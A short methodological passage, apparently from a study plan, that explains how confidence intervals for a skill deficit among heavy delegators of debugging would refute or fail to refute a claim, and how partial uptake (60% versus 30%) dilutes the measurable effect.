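For example, a study would refute the claim if heavy delegators scored 0.02 standard deviations lower, with an interval from 0.10 lower to 0.06 higher. A deficit of 0.06, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.02 higher, would neither confirm nor refute the claim, even though it isn't statistically significant.

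The refutation also holds only if the logs show that the setting changed who did the debugging for about 60% of people. If the figure were only 30%, an effect of 0.2 would produce a gap of 0.06, which the first of these intervals could not rule out.
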